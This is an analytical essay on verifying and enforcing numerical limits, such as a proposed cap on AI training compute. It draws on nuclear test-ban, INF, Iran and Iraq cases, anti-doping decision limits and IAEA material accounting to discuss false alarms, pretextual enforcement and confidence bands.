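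On the day of the second test, the White House said the experiments had shown that CORRTEX, "our preferred method", was effective, according to a statement at the Reagan Library. The negotiators then wrote new verification rules. The final protocol provided for both on-site and seismic measurement of tests with a planned yield above 50 kt, inspections above 35 kt, and the exchange of geological data, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Threshold Test Ban Treaty (TTBT)* (2017). The Senate consented unanimously on September 25, 1990, and ratification was complete on December 11.

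### What ratification left unsettled

The US government never withdrew its accusation. In February 1990 George H. W. Bush's administration dropped the phrase "likely violation" from its annual report to Congress, but said that "past evidence suggested" that a number of Soviet tests had exceeded the limit. Van der Vink and Paine read the new wording as allowing that American analysts might have misinterpreted the evidence, but it was equally consistent with Soviet cheating.

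Outsiders could not settle the question because the best data stayed secret. The Soviet Union had given the United States the yields of five past tests as part of the ratification process, and by several accounts it was willing to let Washington publish them, but the American government refused. The Natural Resources Defense Council and a lawyers' group sued for their release, but the court dismissed the case after the Soviet Union dissolved. In 1989, a Soviet journal published the yields of many older tests. Van der Vink and Paine could compare four of these with readings from a seismic station in Norway, and the figures agreed to within a factor of 1.3. That agreement would not have reassured anyone who, like Heritage, distrusted Soviet data.

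Seismologists also learned that a single correction did not fit the whole Soviet site. Ringdal and Marshall (1989), in *Yield determination of Soviet underground nuclear explosions*, studied 96 explosions at Shagan River, the part of the Kazakh site where the largest tests took place. They compared P waves with Lg waves, which travel through the crust and so avoid the deeper rock that distorts P waves. The correction seemed to differ by about 0.15 magnitude units between the southwest and the northeast of the area. By Evernden and Marsh's formula, an explosion in the southwest would look one and a half times as large as an identical one in the northeast. If the largest tests were in the southwest, this difference could account for the 25 kt that Evernden and Marsh could not explain. Ringdal and Marshall were more confident about the relative sizes of the explosions than about their yields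 in kilotons, because they had only one Soviet explosion to fix the scale, a 1965 test whose yield of 111 kt they had inferred from the size of its crater.

The United States never used the ratified measurement rules on a Soviet explosion. The Soviet Union had carried out its last nuclear test on October 24, 1990, seven weeks before the treaty came into force.

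## Arbitrary enforcement and pretextual enforcement

If State A destroys State B's data center because of its own estimate of 1.1 × 10^26 operations, B's allies will probably say both that the attack was arbitrary and that the estimate was only an excuse. Either accusation can be true without the other.

Enforcement is arbitrary when the enforcer treats similar conduct differently for reasons unrelated to the rule. Suppose A estimates that State C has also used 1.1 × 10^26 operations, but leaves C alone because an official left the report on C unread. Nobody in A acted in bad faith, and A may sincerely want to enforce its limit, but it attacked B and not C for a reason unrelated to that limit.

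Enforcement is pretextual when the alleged crossing is an excuse for an action the enforcer wanted to take for other reasons. Suppose B really used 3 × 10^26 operations, but A had decided a year earlier to cripple B's AI industry and was waiting for an excuse. A correctly finds that B crossed the line but misstates why it is attacking.

Enforcement is pretextual if the enforcer would have found another excuse to act had its estimate come out at half the limit. It is arbitrary if the enforcer would have spared a friendly state with the same estimate, although the rule makes no exception for friends. Some enforcers act only when a state has really crossed the line and they also dislike that state. Their stated reason is real, but they apply the rule selectively, so "arbitrary" describes them better than "pretextual".

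Critics may also complain that the number is arbitrary. Nothing dangerous happens at exactly 10^26 operations, and the 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests came out of bargaining inside Nixon's cabinet. But any numerical limit has to fall somewhere, and how the number was chosen doesn't determine whether a government enforces it fairly. A government can apply a number chosen for convenience consistently, as traffic courts do with speed limits, or apply a carefully justified one only to its enemies. The complaint is stronger when the response is all or nothing, because a state at 101% of the limit then loses a data center while a state at 99% loses nothing.

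### Why enforcement near a limit invites suspicion

The argument for suspicion has four premises:

1. Near the limit, the enforcer's finding depends largely on measurement error.
2. The enforcer therefore treats like conduct differently.
3. The enforcer chooses the method of measurement, the moment to act and the evidence to publish.
4. Onlookers cannot check the finding for themselves.

If all this is true, onlookers cannot tell an honest enforcer from one that is using the limit as a pretext.

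An enforcer can answer the point about measurement error by saying that the rival chose to go near the limit. If the enforcer's measurements have a factor of uncertainty of 1.3, the rival can make a false alarm unlikely by staying 23% below the limit, which is a modest demand. With an outsider's factor of 3.4, the rival would have to stay 71% below, and it does not know the enforcer's factor unless the enforcer publishes it. The answer therefore works only for quantities that the enforcer can measure well. The point about measurement error also does not apply to large violations, which any method applied in good faith would detect.

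Whether measurement error leads to arbitrary treatment is harder to settle, because a state can be singled out through bad luck rather than caprice. Suppose B and C each train a model with 0.8 × 10^26 operations. A estimates B's run at 1.1 × 10^26 and C's at 0.7 × 10^26, and attacks only B. A's officials had a reason connected with the rule, since they acted on the best evidence they had. Similarly, a police officer who stops one of two equally fast drivers because the radar gun read high has not acted capriciously. If A would have attacked any state with that reading, its decision was not arbitrary, although the result was a matter of luck. This defense fails once A knows that its method is biased, because A is then choosing to keep an error that harms the same state every time. The comparison with the driver is also limited, because the driver can contest the reading in court before paying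 a fine, while B cannot appeal an attack that has already happened.

The enforcer's freedom to choose a method can do more damage than the error in any one method. Suppose B's run is at 80% of the limit and A has three independent methods, each with an uncertainty of a factor of 2. If A combines the three estimates properly, the chance of a false alarm is 14%. If A reports only the highest, the chance is 60%, even though that estimate is genuine. Even leaders who sincerely fear B have a motive to do this. *Responding to uncertainty*, a survey experiment on cyber and physical attacks, identifies certainty of attribution as one influence on public support for retaliation, so a government that admits its doubts may lose support at home. Vague rules give leaders more discretion. In *Manipulating Public Beliefs about Alliance Compliance*, Reiter and Greenhill (2024) argue from two experiments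 with American adults that flexible treaty language lets politicians influence whether the public thinks an ally's treaty has been broken.

A could give up much of this freedom by publishing its formula and assumptions before it takes any measurements. That would stop A from picking the highest figure. A would still have to use judgment for some inputs, such as how many of B's chips worked on the run, and could still decide whether and when to act on the result. Publishing the method would also let B look for a bias in it to exploit.

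Onlookers can check some things themselves. Anyone can buy satellite images, which Epoch AI's researchers used to work out the size of Huawei's Horinger campus, but these images do not show what the chips are computing. An enforcer may have an honest reason to withhold its evidence about the run, since publishing it could expose an informant, but a dishonest enforcer would give the same reason. Secrecy is therefore weak evidence of bad faith, but it does not reduce any suspicion onlookers already had.

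### What onlookers can infer from an enforcer's record

Onlookers can learn little about the enforcer from a single finding near the limit, but more from a series of findings. The numbers below are illustrative, not estimates for any real government.

Suppose onlookers think B trains its models exactly at the limit. An honest enforcer acts only when its estimate is over the limit, which happens half the time for such runs. An opportunist wants to attack anyway, so it always announces a violation. The onlookers start with a 20% suspicion that A is an opportunist, so among 100 enforcers like A they would expect 20 opportunists and 80 honest ones. After one measurement, all 20 opportunists and 40 of the honest enforcers would have acted, so seeing A act raises the suspicion to 20 out of 60, or 33%. It rises to 50% after two actions in a row and to 67% after three, because only 10 of the honest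 enforcers would have acted all three times.

Better instruments would not help A here, because the odds for a run exactly at the limit stay even. The onlookers' estimate of the size of B's runs matters more. The table shows the result for k = 2 and the same initial suspicion of 20%.

| Onlookers think B's runs are at | Chance that an honest enforcer acts | Suspicion after one action | After three actions |
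|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of the limit | 2.5% | 91% | over 99% |
| 80% | 26% | 49% | 93% |
| 100% | 50% | 33% | 67% |
| 125% | 74% | 25% | 39% |
| 200% | 97.5% | 20% | 21% |

After one attack by A, B's friends are nearly convinced that A is an opportunist, because they think B trained at half the limit. Observers who think B trained at twice the limit hardly change their minds about A.

The example assumes that A's errors are independent. If a single wrong assumption affects all three of A's estimates equally, an honest enforcer has a 50% chance of acting all three times, and the suspicion stays at 33%. Overconfidence also makes enforcement weaker evidence of bad faith. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), a study of some 2,000 national security officials, reports that they share the general public's biases in judging uncertainty, despite strong incentives to be accurate. An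 honest but overconfident enforcer might act on 75% of runs at the limit instead of 50%. One action would then raise the suspicion only to 25%, because onlookers would have to allow for incompetence as well as bad faith.

Restraint is stronger evidence of A's motives than action. Suppose an opportunist holds back one time in ten, perhaps because the moment is inconvenient, while an honest enforcer holds back half the time. If A measures one of B's runs and lets it pass, the suspicion that A is an opportunist falls from 20% to about 5%. Onlookers seldom learn of this restraint, though, because governments rarely publish estimates that clear a rival.

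### The 9M729 missile

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km. In July 2014, the United States publicly accused Russia of violating it. In January 2019, with an American withdrawal imminent, the chief of Russia's missile and artillery forces said that the missile in dispute, the 9M729 cruise missile, had a range of 480 km, according to TASS's *Russia's new missile does not violate INF Treaty*. That is 4% below the treaty's 500 km threshold. If the two governments had been arguing over whether the true range was 480 or 520 km, a small error could have decided the matter.

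The INF Treaty allowed a country to test longer-range missiles from a fixed launcher on land if it meant to deploy them on ships or aircraft. In *Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia's INF Treaty Violation*, Coats said that Russia had flown the 9M729 "well over 500 kilometers" from a fixed launcher and then tested the same missile from a mobile launcher at ranges below 500 km. Together, the tests gave Russia a mobile missile with a forbidden range. To support its accusation, the United States therefore had to show that both series of tests used the same missile, and a more precise measurement of range would not have helped it do so.

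Later evidence also suggests that the missile's range is far above the limit. Reuters' *Russia uses missile in Ukraine that led Trump to quit nuclear treaty* (2025) quoted a military source who said a 9M729 had flown over 1,200 km before hitting Ukraine on October 5. Reuters also saw photographs of debris marked "9M729" from an attack that day, and Jeffrey Lewis, a missile expert at Middlebury College, found the parts consistent with that missile. The distance comes from an unnamed source, and Russia may have changed the design since 2019. But 1,200 km is two and a half times the range Russia declared, and CSIS's *9M729 (SSC-8)*, a profile by a Washington research institute, gives a maximum of 2,500 km.

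In 2019 the public still had no way to check the US accusation. The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2018) reports that Washington said it had given Moscow the names of the companies involved and the coordinates of the tests. According to The Diplomat's *Revealed* (2018), proving that the two launchers had fired the same missile would presumably have required intercepted flight data. The United States had reportedly shared some of its intelligence only with European allies. Russia was also selective in what it disclosed. The Diplomat's *Russia Holds Briefing on Alleged INF Treaty-Busting Missile* (2019) notes that Russia displayed the launcher and the canister at its briefing but not the missile.

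Pavel Podvig, an analyst of Russia's nuclear forces, thought the briefing had made it Washington's turn to respond. The Russian general had said that every surface-to-surface missile tested at the site between 2008 and 2014, apart from intercontinental missiles, flew less than the treaty limit. Podvig's *Moscow shows the 9M729 missile* (2019) argued that the United States should say publicly whether that statement was false, and predicted that it would not. A direct answer would probably have exposed few secrets, because Moscow already had the coordinates.

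The case also shows how a justified accusation can serve as a pretext. The Diplomat suggested that the real reason for the withdrawal was not the violation but the influence of John Bolton, then Trump's national security adviser. Barack Obama's administration had made the same accusation, so Trump's officials clearly had not invented the violation as a reason to leave. But Obama's administration had not treated it as sufficient reason to leave the treaty.

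### Iran's heavy water

In 2016 Iran exceeded its limit on heavy water by a tiny but measurable amount. Heavy water is used in some nuclear reactors, including an unfinished Iranian one at Arak. The 2015 nuclear agreement set a threshold of 130 tonnes for Iran's stock, which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) monitored on site. The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2016) reports that inspectors verified 130.0 tonnes on October 25 and 130.1 tonnes on November 8. Between those dates, the agency's director general raised concerns with Iran's vice-president. In its reply, Iran did not dispute the figures and said it was preparing to send 5 tonnes abroad.

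The excess was less than a tenth of one percent, or about two days' output at the design capacity of Iran's production plant. It was Iran's second excess, after the stock reached 130.9 tonnes in February (Reuters, 2016).

Observers agreed on the amount but disagreed about what it meant. State Department spokesman Mark Toner said that Iran had "slightly exceeded" its heavy water limit (State Department, 2016). Murphy (2016), in *Iran once again exceeds a nuclear deal limit*, described the 130 tonnes as a "soft limit", which suggests that the rule was partly vague. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of the IAEA's Fourth Iran Deal Report* found no justification for even a small excess. Heavy water is not radioactive, so Iran could have poured the surplus into a river, and Iran had kept producing it after reaching the cap.

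If the United States had bombed the production plant over 100 kg of heavy water, many governments would have called it a pretext, even though nobody doubted the measurement. A response far out of proportion to the excess is enough to raise that suspicion. Tolerating the excess is also risky, because the incident can be used later. Donald Trump won the presidency on the day the inspectors recorded 130.1 tonnes. When he refused to certify the agreement in October 2017, he cited the two heavy-water excesses as examples of Iranian violations. The amounts had not changed since Toner called the second one slight, but Washington had a new government with a different view of the whole agreement.

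### Iraq's missiles and Iraq's alleged weapons

Before the 2003 invasion, there were two disputes about Iraqi weapons, one of which concerned a missile whose range was close to a numerical limit. The UN Security Council had banned Iraqi missiles with ranges above 150 km. Hans Blix, who headed the UN inspectors, told diplomats that Iraq's Al-Samoud 2 missile had exceeded the limit in 13 of 40 tests, according to *Iraqi Missiles Reported to Exceed U.N. Limits*. The Washington Institute gives the longest range in a test as 183 km, or 22% over. Fox News' *U.N. Inspectors Watch Test Fire of Missile Engine* reported that Iraq told Blix the finished missile would stay below 150 km.

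Blix ruled with the help of a panel, which met in February 2003 with experts from the United States, Britain, Germany, France, Russia, China and Ukraine. Experts from four countries ran simulations using data Iraq had declared, and the panel concluded unanimously that the missile could fly farther than 150 km, according to Blix's letter to Iraq, reproduced by the columnist Galen. Because the limit applied to how far the missile could fly, the 27 shorter flights were no defense. The inspectors declared the missile prohibited and supervised its destruction, which was still incomplete on March 17, according to a United Nations (2003) report. Blix called the destruction a "substantial measure of disarmament", BreakingNews.ie's *Blix* reported.

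The inspectors avoided most of the conditions that make enforcement near a limit look like a pretext. Iraq supplied the data, so it could hardly claim that its accuser had fabricated them. The experts came from countries that disagreed sharply about going to war, and the penalty was the loss of the missiles that broke the rule.

The United States and Britain invaded days later, mainly on the argument that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was reviving its nuclear program. Inspectors found no stockpiles of these weapons after the war. The permitted amount was zero, so the dispute was not about a reading close to a limit. The error was a large bias that a shortage of data helped to sustain. No inspectors worked in Iraq between 1999 and 2002, and NTI's *Iraq Missile Overview* describes that gap as an important reason why George W. Bush's administration thought Iraq had banned weapons.

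The invasion of Iraq was a false alarm if American and British leaders believed their claims about Iraqi weapons, and a pretext if they knew the claims were false. The Pew Research Center's *A Year After Iraq War* (2004) asked people in nine countries which it had been. In France, 82% said that the leaders had mostly lied to provide a reason for invading, as did 69% in Germany, 61% in Russia, 41% in Britain and 31% in the United States. Another 49% of Americans and 48% of Britons said that the leaders had mostly been misinformed by bad intelligence. Among Americans, 65% of Republicans thought their leaders had been misinformed, while 48% of Democrats thought they had lied. It was widely known by then that inspectors had found no stockpiles, so these groups differed mostly in their opinion of the governments involved.

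The damage to American credibility went beyond Iraq. In Germany, 82% said the war had left them less confident that the United States was trustworthy. In Britain, which had fought alongside the United States, 58% said the same.

### Whether better evidence would persuade anyone

One response is that hostile audiences allege a pretext however good the data are, so an enforcer gains little by measuring more accurately. The strongest experimental support comes from *Persuasion and Backlash from International Law in Global Swing States* (Chaudoin and Lim, 2025), which surveyed 6,742 people in India, Indonesia, South Africa and Turkey, countries not firmly aligned with either the West or its adversaries. All respondents read that Russia had invaded Ukraine. Some also read that the United States had accused Russian leaders of war crimes, and others that the International Criminal Court had.

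The American accusation made people slightly less likely, on average, to think Russia guilty. Chaudoin and Lim explain this with a version of Bayes' rule in which the audience judges the accuser as well as the accused:

probability of guilt after the accusation = πσ / [πσ + (1 − π)(1 − σ)]

Here π is the person's prior belief in guilt and σ is how often they expect the accuser to be right. If someone starts at 60% and expects the accuser to be right 70% of the time, an accusation raises their belief to 78%. If they expect the accuser to be right only 40% of the time, the accusation is evidence of innocence and lowers their belief to 50%.

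The survey results roughly followed this pattern, but the effects were much smaller. The American accusation lowered belief in Russia's guilt by about 4 points out of 100 among people who thought Russia guilty but distrusted the United States. The court's accusation raised it by almost 3 points among people who doubted Russia's guilt but trusted the court, although that result could be due to chance. Each accusation also changed trust in the accuser, lowering it by about 1.5 points for the United States and raising it by about 1.8 for the court. Chaudoin and Lim suggest that people may assume a court, unlike a government, has weighed evidence before it accuses anyone.

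None of the respondents saw any evidence, so the experiment shows only that people give little weight to what a distrusted government says. *Smoke and Mirrors* (Morse and Pratt 2025) tested what happens when someone presents evidence. About 2,800 Americans read about an unnamed country accused of invading a neighbor or abusing human rights. When its government denied the charge, respondents became less certain of its guilt and less willing to punish it. When a UN expert body then contradicted the denial on the facts, citing physical evidence and eyewitnesses in the invasion story, the denial lost its effect. Reminding respondents that critics had accused the UN of bias made no detectable difference. Roughly 300 foreign policy officials from several countries reacted much as the public did.

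These respondents had no stake in the invented dispute, so they were easier to persuade than Russians would be about the 9M729 or the French about Iraq. But an enforcer usually needs to convince third countries that might join sanctions or condemn an attack, rather than its rival's supporters, and many people in those countries have not made up their minds. Friendly audiences can be as stubborn as hostile ones. WorldPublicOpinion's *Americans Continue to Believe Iraq Supported Al-Qaeda, Had WMD* reports that 54% of Americans polled after the war still thought Iraq had possessed banned weapons or a major program to make them.

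A more accurate estimate would therefore help State A most if a body that third countries trust had checked it, but even that might not be enough. In Morse and Pratt's experiment, the accused government did better by admitting the act and pleading special circumstances than by denying it, and the UN's reply only partly undid the effect. If State B admitted to a run of 1.1 × 10^26 operations and said that it was for medical research, a perfect measurement would not help State A answer that claim.

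## Confidence bands around a limit

An enforcer can reduce false alarms without better instruments by refusing to act on estimates too close to the limit. If State A's limit is 10^26 operations, it could treat an estimate of 1.1 × 10^26 as inconclusive and declare a violation only when an estimate is well above that. A confidence band is the margin around the limit within which A treats a measurement as inconclusive. The decision limit is the measured value at which A declares a violation.

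### Who carries the risk of error

The standard guide to such margins is *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012) from the International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML), better known as JCGM 106, after the joint committee that wrote it. It deals mainly with goods and laboratory samples, where an inspector can hurt the producer by rejecting a good item or hurt the consumer by accepting a bad one. With a red line, the rival is in the producer's position, while the enforcer and anyone it is trying to protect are in the consumer's.

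Under the simplest rule, called simple acceptance, an item passes if its measured value is within the limit. The two sides share the risk of a mistake, which can reach 50% for a measurement very close to the limit. They therefore usually agree beforehand on how accurate the measurements must be. In one of the guide's examples, a measuring instrument may be off by no more than a set amount, and the inspector's margin of error can be at most a third of that amount.

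Guarded acceptance places the decision limit inside the legal limit, and an item passes only if its measured value is within the decision limit. With a margin of two standard deviations between the two limits, an accepted item has at most a 2.3% chance of breaking the legal limit. The producer carries more of the risk, because compliant items near the legal limit fail.

Guarded rejection places the decision limit outside the legal limit, which shifts the risk to the consumer. It suits an authority that wants clear evidence before it penalizes anyone. The guide gives the example of police with a radar gun whose standard error is 2%. To be 99.9% sure that a driver has exceeded a limit of 100 km/h, they should ticket only drivers measured at about 107 km/h or more.

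Each guarded rule makes one kind of mistake rarer and the other more common. A result inside the band proves neither compliance nor a violation. The Reagan administration confused the two rules when it called Soviet nuclear tests a likely violation. The Soviet Union had not met the standard for guarded acceptance, and the administration treated that as a finding of violation under guarded rejection.

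### Anti-doping limits

The World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) uses guarded rejection for several drugs that it prohibits only above a set concentration, such as the asthma medicine salbutamol. WADA's *Izšķiršanas robežas apstiprinātā sliekšņa vielu daudzuma noteikšanai* (2019), the Latvian edition of rules that the agency has since revised, sets out the method. Each drug has a threshold, the highest concentration allowed in urine, and a higher decision limit:

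decision limit = threshold + 1.645 × largest permitted standard error

On a bell curve, only 5% of results lie more than 1.645 standard deviations above the center. An athlete whose true concentration is exactly at the threshold therefore has at most about a 5% chance of a false finding. For salbutamol, the formula gives 1.0 + 1.645 × 0.10, or 1.16 micrograms per milliliter, which WADA rounded up to 1.2.

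| Drug | Threshold | Largest permitted standard error | Decision limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salbutamol | 1.0 µg/ml | 10% | 1.2 µg/ml |
| Cannabis (carboxy-THC) | 150 ng/ml | 10% | 180 ng/ml |
| Formoterol | 40 ng/ml | 15% | 50 ng/ml |
| Pseudoephedrine | 150 µg/ml | 5% | 170 µg/ml |

Rounding the limit up gave athletes extra protection. The formula gives about 162 for pseudoephedrine, and rounding this up to 170 lowers the chance of a false finding at the threshold to about 0.4%. Laboratories also dropped surplus digits from their results, so a salbutamol reading of 1.25 counted as 1.2 and did not exceed the limit.

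A result between the threshold and the decision limit counted as negative, so the athlete was not punished, but the laboratory still advised the authorities to consider it when they planned future tests. WADA did not apply the threshold to athletes who seemed to be hiding something. If a sample contained salbutamol and a banned diuretic or another masking agent, any amount of salbutamol counted as a finding unless the athlete had a medical exemption for it.

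A band allows for laboratory error, but it cannot correct a badly chosen threshold. In 2013, WADA raised its cannabis threshold tenfold, from 15 to 150 ng/ml, to reduce findings that might come from use outside competition. The dispute over the cyclist Chris Froome's salbutamol result also concerned the threshold. Cycling Weekly's *WADA defends salbutamol rules after criticism over Chris Froome case* reports that Ken Fitch, who helped establish the salbutamol rules, gave evidence for Froome and admitted a "terrible blunder" in the research behind them. WADA insisted the threshold was correct, and German Sport University Cologne's *S3 beta 2 agonists* gives the same figure for 2026. If Fitch was right, an athlete who had taken only the permitted dose could exceed the threshold even if the laboratory's measurement was perfectly accurate.

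### Nuclear material accounting

Nuclear inspectors use a similar method to check whether plutonium or uranium has gone missing. The permitted loss is zero, but no plant can measure its stock exactly. Inspectors from the IAEA calculate the material unaccounted for (MUF):

MUF = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

In a plant that handles material in bulk, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) expects the material unaccounted for (MUF) to differ from zero even if nobody has taken anything. Its safeguards glossary lists an expected standard error of 0.2% for uranium enrichment and 1% for plutonium reprocessing, which extracts plutonium from used reactor fuel. Inspectors choose an acceptable false-alarm rate in advance, for example 1%, and investigate only if the MUF exceeds the threshold set by that rate.

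Lyman (2005), in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion*, described an older standard that combined a 5% false-alarm rate with a 95% chance of detecting a real loss. To meet both conditions, a loss must equal 3.29 standard errors: 1.645 to reach the alarm threshold, and another 1.645 so that random error rarely pulls the measured loss back below it. Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology calculated that this comes to 246 kg of plutonium for the large Japanese reprocessing plant at Rokkasho, with a 1% error and one stocktaking a year.

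The IAEA treats 8 kg as enough for a possible bomb, so the smallest loss that could be reliably detected was more than 30 bombs' worth. The alarm would go off at a measured shortfall of 123 kg. If someone removed 8 kg during the year, the chance of an alarm would be about 6%, compared with 5% if nothing were missing. Reducing false alarms to 1% would raise the smallest reliably detectable loss to almost 300 kg.

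The agency never made these standards binding. Cochran noted in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (2005) that an advisory group proposed them in 1977 as provisional guidelines. Lyman thought the agency should accept more false alarms in return for a better chance of detecting theft, as travelers do at airports. That tradeoff is sensible when an alarm leads to an investigation, but not when it leads to an attack.

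### A decision limit for training compute

State A can adapt WADA's method to training compute. Because the errors in A's inputs multiply, A has to multiply the limit by a factor instead of adding a fixed margin:

decision limit = limit × e^(1.645σ)

If A's factor of uncertainty is k = 2, σ is 0.354 and the decision limit is 1.79 × 10^26 operations. A run exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of causing a false alarm. To be caught 95% of the time, a run has to exceed the decision limit by another factor of 1.79, or 3.2 times the limit in total. With k = 1.3, the decision limit is 1.25 times the limit, and A catches 95% of runs at 1.55 times the limit.

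| True size of the run | A declares a violation, k = 2 | k = 1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% of the limit | 1% | under 0.1% |
| 100% | 5% | 5% |
| 125% | 16% | 51% |
| 150% | 31% | 92% |
| 200% | 62% | over 99.9% |
| 320% | 95% | over 99.9% |

When k = 2, a compliant run at 80% of the limit has a 26% chance of a false alarm without a band and a 1% chance with one. For ten such runs with independent errors, the band lowers the chance of at least one false alarm from 95% to 11%. But with the band, A misses 69% of runs at one and a half times the limit.

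If A also wants strong evidence before it declares B compliant, it can use guarded acceptance and clear only runs it estimates at below 0.56 × 10^26. The full confidence band then extends from 0.56 to 1.79 × 10^26, or from 0.80 to 1.25 × 10^26 with k = 1.3. A's estimate of 1.1 × 10^26 lies inside both bands, so A should neither accuse B nor clear it.

A 5% false-alarm rate may be too high when the response is an attack. If A allowed only one false alarm in a thousand at the limit, as in the speeding example, its decision limit would be 3.0 × 10^26 with k = 2, or 1.5 × 10^26 with k = 1.3.

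The gap between crossing the limit and being reliably caught can also be measured in time. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that the training compute of frontier models was growing four to five times a year. If the compute of B's largest runs grows 4.5-fold a year, it takes about nine months to rise from the limit to 3.2 times the limit. With k = 1.3, the gap is three and a half months. At Epoch AI's estimated rate of progress, the best models gain about 11 points on its capabilities index in nine months, roughly twice the difference between its estimates for Kimi K3 and Claude Fable 5.

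The growth rate is uncertain, and Anthropic's disclosure about its training compute suggests that recent growth has been slower at some companies. If B's runs grew only as fast as the world's AI computing capacity, 2.6-fold a year, the gaps would be 15 months and five and a half months. B has more time inside the band when growth is slower, though its models may also improve less during that time.

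### Whether the rival will fill the band

Critics of confidence bands argue that the decision limit becomes the real limit. If B learns that A will not act on any estimate below 1.79 × 10^26, it has less reason to stop at 10^26. Nuclear inspectors call this tactic "diversion into MUF" (material unaccounted for). The plant operator removes material, lets the loss appear in the accounts as unexplained, and hopes the IAEA will attribute it to measurement error.

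But B cannot predict A's random error. If B trains at 1.79 times the limit, it has an even chance of being found in violation. To keep that chance to 5%, it must stay at the official limit. Without a band, the same caution would hold B to 56% of the limit, so the band lets a cautious rival safely train up to the level the rule already allows.

If B is bolder and will accept a one-in-three chance of an attack, it will train at about 86% of the limit without a band and 154% with one. Most governments would not risk a data center worth billions of dollars for a slightly larger model, but a government might if it expected the next model to decide the contest.

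Repeated violations are riskier for B. If B starts at the limit and trains a new model every three months, with 4.5-fold annual growth, its third run will be a little over twice the limit. With k = 2, A has a 78% chance of declaring a violation by then if the errors are independent, and a 68% chance if all the error is shared.

Cochran estimated that a country with a large reprocessing plant could divert 8 kg of plutonium in about a month without detection. A country that needed only one bomb could stop then. If a country diverted that amount every month at a plant like Rokkasho, the annual loss of 96 kg would have about a 36% chance of setting off the alarm. If inspectors add up the unexplained losses over several years and the errors are independent, the chance rises to 57% after two years and 72% after three.

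A could also answer the objection by moving the official limit. If it considers runs above 10^26 operations dangerous, it can set the limit at 0.56 × 10^26 and the decision limit at 10^26. B would then have to give up some harmless training, and A would have to say that its limit already includes a margin, so that nobody adds a second one. WADA does this for the hormone hCG, whose threshold already allows for measurement error and so also serves as the decision limit.

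### Narrowing the band

A smaller factor of uncertainty makes both mistakes less likely, but B holds most of the information A needs to reduce it. The table starts from the earlier estimate for an outsider who has found B's data center and shows how the factor changes as B provides more information that A can confirm. It assumes inspectors can count the chips to within 10%. The last row treats the 6% error that Dean and Larsen expect from robust audits as a factor of 1.06.

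| What A knows | k | Decision limit | Caught 95% of the time | Gap at 4.5-fold growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only what it can see from outside | 3.4 | 2.8 × limit | 7.8 × limit | 16 months |
| Also the number format | 2.7 | 2.3 | 5.3 | 13 months |
| Also the number and type of chips | 1.75 | 1.6 | 2.6 | 7.5 months |
| Also the run's length and share of the chips | 1.3 | 1.25 | 1.55 | 3.5 months |
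| Audited compute accounts | 1.06 | 1.05 | 1.1 | under 1 month |

B could begin by declaring each large run in advance, with its location, dates, chips and number format. Even a false declaration would give inspectors something specific to check. A could also make the band conditional on honesty, as WADA does with masking agents, by applying the wider margin only to declared runs.

Inspectors would not have to examine every chip. The IAEA uses this formula to decide how many items to check:

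n = N × (1 − β^(1/D))

N is the total number of items, D is the number that would have to be false for the violation to succeed, and β is the acceptable chance of missing all of them. If B secretly used a tenth of its 32,000 chips for a forbidden run, inspectors who chose 24 chips at random would have a 90% chance of picking at least one of those used in the run. If B used a hundredth, they would need to choose 230 for the same chance. The formula assumes that examining a chip reveals what it has been doing, which current chips are not built to guarantee.

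Yonadav Shavit's 2023 paper *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* proposed a way to meet that condition. Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model they were training, and inspectors would compare the snapshots with the developer's record of the run. This method cannot find chips that B has never declared, so A would still have to look for hidden data centers.

Calibration is also necessary because a confidence band does not remove bias. The OIML guide assumes that analysts have already corrected every significant systematic error they know of. If A's estimates are consistently 40% too high, a run at the limit has a 24% chance of exceeding the decision limit, rather than the intended 5%. A larger bias, like the one in Nesov's first guess about the Opus 4 models, can push an estimate above even the decision limit of 2.8 × 10^26 that an outsider with k = 3.4 would use.

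B could help A find such a bias by training a model of known size while A measured it by its usual methods, much as the superpowers measured each other's nuclear explosions in 1988. One shared test would not show how much A's errors vary. In the OIML guide's example, a laboratory that tests animals for the steroid nandrolone estimated its random error from ten samples, so it used a multiplier of 1.83 instead of 1.645. With three calibration runs, A's multiplier would be 2.92, and its decision limit would be 2.8 times the limit even if those runs suggested k = 2.

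B could also cheat on the calibration. If it ran its chips at 30% of peak speed in the shared test and at 50% afterward, A would underestimate later runs by 40%. Inspectors would have to choose some of the calibration runs themselves, or confirm that B's normal runs used the same settings.

Independent assessors could carry out the tests and hold the confidential data. Their appointment could depend on a test like the one WADA uses for its laboratories. WADA sends the laboratories samples to see how closely their results agree, and each laboratory must show that its standard error is within the permitted maximum. Before declaring a violation, an AI assessor could likewise be required to show, on runs of known size, that its factor of uncertainty was no more than 1.3. Each government would then know in advance how much error it was accepting.

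Recent work on verification is optimistic about what states could eventually build. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a 2025 report by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, identifies six largely independent approaches. One uses security features built into chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to them, and three rely on people, for example through whistleblower protection programs. If several approaches were used together, a cheat would have to defeat more than one. But the report says many of the technologies do not yet exist or have not undergone adversarial testing. An enforcer that drew a red line today would have to rely mostly on accounts, inspections and informants.

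### The security cost of transparency

More accurate verification can make a state easier to attack. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that this is the main obstacle to arms control. An agreement needs enough monitoring to show that each side is complying, but the same monitoring can reveal weaknesses an enemy could exploit. If no level of monitoring is both informative enough and safe enough, the states will keep arming even though both would prefer a deal. Coe and Vaynman found evidence of this in Iraq after the Gulf War, among the great powers between the world wars, and in the Cold War.

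The problem is especially severe for a red line on AI, because the state that wants the information is also threatening sabotage. To reduce A's uncertainty from a factor of 3.4 to 1.3, B would have to reveal where its chips are, how many it has, and when they are working on an important run. A could use the same information to choose its targets. If the agreement later broke down, B could stop the inspections, but A would still have the information it had gathered.

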